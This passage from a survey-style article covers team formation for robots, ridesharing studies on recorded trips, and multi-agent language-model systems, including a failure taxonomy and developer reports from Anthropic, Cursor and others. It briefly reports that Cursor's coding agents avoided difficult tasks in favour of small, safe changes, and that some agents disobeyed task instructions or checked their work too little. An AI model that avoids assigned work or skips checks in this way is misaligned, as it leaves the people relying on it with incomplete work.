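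Cao and colleagues also tried to learn the characteristic function itself by training a model to predict a team's score from its members' descriptions. They used the model to rank all 210 possible teams in the smaller pool and all 35,960 in the larger one. In the smaller pool, which supplied the training data, the top-ranked team scored 20.7% on GSM8K with refinement, less than half the score of a random team. In the larger pool, the model's selections beat random teams by 4 to 7 points in all four tests on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

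## What robots, ridesharing data and working agent systems show

### Robots with different sensors

A robot cannot hand its camera to a teammate, a constraint that software agents do not face. In 2006, Lovekesh Vig and Julie Adams adapted Shehory and Kraus's greedy method for forming teams to handle this constraint, and tested it in simulation and on real robots. As far as they knew, nobody had run an algorithm of this kind on a real multi-robot system before.

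The original method adds up the resources of a team's members and compares the total with what the task needs. This can fail when a task needs one robot that can both push a box and see where it is going. A robot with a bumper and a robot with a camera have the right equipment between them, but neither can do the job. Vig and Adams therefore added constraints on which sensors must be on the same robot. The basic skill game has the same weakness because it credits a team with every skill that any member has. A modeller can get around this by treating "pushes and sees" as a single skill.

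Also in 2006, Lynne Parker and Fang Tang described ASyMTRe, a system that lets robots share a sensor's readings even when they can't share the sensor. For example, a robot that cannot work out its own position can get it from a teammate with a laser scanner. ASyMTRe looks for ways to connect sensors, software and motors across several robots so that each robot gets the information it needs. Parker and Tang applied it to moving robots to set destinations and to pushing a box. In this approach, a team's abilities depend on the connections its members can set up as well as on their equipment.

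Vig and Adams's greedy method does not guarantee the best partition, although the best one is easy to find for a handful of robots, since five robots have only 52 partitions. In 2015, Rahwan and colleagues still described surveillance by autonomous sensors as a potential application, along with virtual power plants, radio networks and bulk buying. They called coalition structure generation only a first step towards real systems, because it leaves out details that may be critical in a particular field.

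### Ridesharing on recorded trips

Ridesharing fits the partition model well, because each traveller takes a seat in one car and the route determines what the group saves. Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues (2017) adapted their search over mergers of linked teams to this problem in *A cooperative game-theoretic approach to the social ridesharing problem*. In their model, people can share a car only if social links connect them, and each car has five seats.

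The researchers took starting points and destinations from GPS recordings of 17,621 journeys in Beijing, and social links from a crawl of Twitter with 41.6 million accounts. The two datasets cover different people, so the researchers combined part of the Twitter network with unrelated journeys. The savings are therefore for plausible commuters rather than a real group of friends.

With 50 commuters, half of whom owned cars, the best partition, found by exact search, cut total travel costs by 36.22% compared with no sharing. When only 10% owned cars, it cut them by 23.49%. A greedy method, in which each driver heads for the nearest available stop, saved at most 19.55%.

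The cost model explains much of the saving. Anyone without a lift pays €3 for public transport, while fuel costs €0.06 per kilometre, so a detour of up to 50 kilometres costs no more than the ticket it replaces. Car owners always drive their own cars in these tests, so sharing fills empty seats with people who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, and it cannot reduce the total distance driven by car.

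The saving of 36.22% also depends on commuters not minding when they travel. When they set time windows for leaving and arriving, the saving was at most 8.79%, and only 3.62% if departures were spread evenly over six hours. In a further test, the saving was 14.24% when only the drivers were flexible, by up to an hour either way.

Time windows make the search faster because they rule out many groups. For 100 people, the algorithm took at most about two hours to find the optimum without time windows and 30 seconds with them. With time windows, it could solve problems with 200 people in less than a day.

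For 2,000 people, the researchers stopped the search after 100 seconds and could guarantee only that its partition cost at most 1.41 times the minimum. If the optimum saved 36%, a partition at that limit would save only about 10%, although the true result may be much closer to the optimum. C-Link, a heuristic that merges the most promising pair of teams at each step, found cheaper partitions in the same time when there were fewer than 1,600 people. At 2,000 people, its partitions cost 2.28 times as much on average.

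Bistaffa and colleagues divided each car's costs using the kernel, which contains the payments that give any two people in the same car equally strong threats against each other. One passenger's threat against another is the most that any group containing the first but not the second could gain by leaving. Unlike the core, the kernel is never empty. Calculating the payments for 2,000 people took less than an hour.

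*Coalition Formation in Ridesharing with Walking Options* (2022) objects that the method needs information about users' social networks and that it is unrealistic to assume riders never walk to meet a car.

Limiting each group to two trips makes the best grouping much easier to find. *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks* (2013) represents each taxi trip as a point in a network and links two trips if one taxi could combine them. The best grouping is then a maximum matching, which a computer can find in polynomial time.

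*Route-cost-assignment with joint user and operator behavior as a many-to-one stable matching* (2017) assigned 755 New York taxi riders to shared routes in 36 seconds on a desktop computer. The total distance driven fell by about a fifth, from 1,996.9 miles to 1,588.4, and 523 riders shared a taxi. Distance could fall because riders who shared a taxi no longer needed one each, whereas the car owners in the Beijing tests all kept driving.

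These studies rearrange trips that people made separately and assume that travellers will accept the new arrangement, so they measure the potential savings from sharing rather than actual savings.

### Records of failed agent teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, or records of every message and action in a run, from seven open-source language-model systems. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Human experts identified 14 kinds of failure from a smaller set of traces, and a language model then labelled the rest. The table shows each category's share of all recorded failures.

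| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

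None of the 14 kinds of failure is a missing skill, which is the only reason a team fails in a skill game. This is partly because the agents in these systems often run the same model under different role descriptions and so have much the same abilities. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of failures, although Pappu and colleagues found that teams often fail to make full use of their experts. This category would miss much of that problem, because teams that compromise with an expert do not ignore the expert's input.

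Counting failures does not show which ones cause a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and compared successful runs with failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so the most common failure in the table may often be a harmless part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checking was a strong sign that a run had failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot compare them with successful runs.

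The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same final answers and failure definitions, and found that the models could disagree about why a run had failed. Cemri and colleagues' sample also leaves out commercial products, because the products' developers do not release traces.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts three to five subagents that work in parallel. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

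Few developers compare their system with a single agent, as was done here, but the two sides probably did not have equal token budgets. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as one agent. It attributes the gains mainly to the extra tokens. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Kim and colleagues matched the token budgets and found that the best team gained only about 9% on web research, though they used a different test.

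Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a second project, in which 16 identical agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. For one type, it needed GCC, an established compiler, for part of the start-up code.

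The 16 agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to fix. When they moved on to Linux, which was effectively one large task, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. This let the agents divide the work by fixing different bugs, although their skills had not changed.

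Agents of equal status did worse at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that 20 agents got only as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock on a shared coordination file. Carlini's agents may have avoided this because they used a separate file for each task. After Cursor replaced the locks, its agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

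Lin's team then gave agents different roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents used this system to write more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The number of lines is weak evidence of the browser's quality, and Lin does not report how far a single agent or a smaller team would have got with the same budget.

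Smaller companies have published less favorable figures. *The Agent Team That Found More and Failed* (Bartak, 2026) describes a trial in which a team of research agents produced more accepted findings than a single agent but resolved fewer research briefs. The company did not keep the team. The team had a higher value than the single agent only if the company counted findings rather than resolved briefs.

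SoluTerminal (2026), in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, examined a week of its own use of coding agents. Messages from other agents triggered 57% of its spending on Claude, while people triggered about 20%. The median turn triggered by another agent involved a context of about 500,000 tokens, so even a short message could be expensive. SoluTerminal did not measure what those messages achieved, so the figure does not show whether the coordination was worth the cost.

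Developers choose which projects to write about, and successful ones make better advertisements. Anthropic and Cursor also sell the models or tools their agents use. Anyone can inspect the published code for the compiler and the browser, so these accounts are good evidence that a large team can finish a particular project. But it is hard to estimate from them how often such teams fail, because developers rarely write about abandoned projects.

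### How working systems choose agents

None of these accounts describes a search for the best partition. According to Eslami, most deployed systems either fix in advance which agents communicate or let every agent send its output to all the others. In systems with fixed roles, such as Lin's and the simulated software company ChatDev, a designer chooses the kinds of agent before any task arrives. Lin's team did match models to roles, after finding that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding.

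A lead agent can choose the team for each task, but it may need strict instructions to choose well. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Others gave their subagents such vague instructions that one researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompt that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

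Choosing agents can also fail because of formatting mistakes. AgentVerse, a research system, has a language model recruit a set number of agents and describe them in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) tested it with Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model, and found that formatting mistakes, notably in this step, caused 22% to 57% of its errors on three benchmarks. The researchers picked this case because its results were unusual, and stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes.

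A lead agent that needs another coder can usually start another copy of the same model, but a rescue team that needs a second medic has to take one from somewhere else. The rule that each agent belongs to only one team matters less for software agents than for robots or cars. The main limit is the budget, so the problem is deciding how many copies are worth their cost, which is closer to the problem that Eslami's router solves than to coalition structure generation. Capacity becomes scarce again when agents share hardware. SoluTerminal's agents used to ask one another for machine capacity, but the company now has them claim it through a lock.

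Choosing agents by their declared skills comes closest to a skill game. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets each agent publish a card listing its skills so that other agents can find the skills they need. The card lists what the developer says the agent can do, but not how well the agent does it. In Cao and colleagues' tests, routing questions by such descriptions worked well for some teams and badly for others.
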